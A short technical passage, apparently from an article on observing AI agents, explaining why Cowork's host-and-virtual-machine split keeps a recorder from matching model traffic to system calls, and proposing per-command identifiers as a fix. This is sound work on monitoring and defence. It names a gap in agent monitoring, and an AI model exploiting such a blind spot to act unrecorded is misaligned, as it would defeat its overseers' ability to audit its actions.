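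Cowork's design also makes tracing difficult because model traffic passes through the host while system calls happen in a virtual machine. The harness originally ran inside the virtual machine with the commands, but Anthropic moved it to the host because a failure at start-up had made the whole product unusable. A probe inside the virtual machine therefore can't capture the conversation between the harness and the model. AgentSight's ancestry clue doesn't work either, because neither kernel has a process tree that includes both the harness and the commands. To match model traffic to system calls reliably, the harness would have to send an identifier with each command, and the recorder inside the virtual machine would have to attach it to the resulting events.
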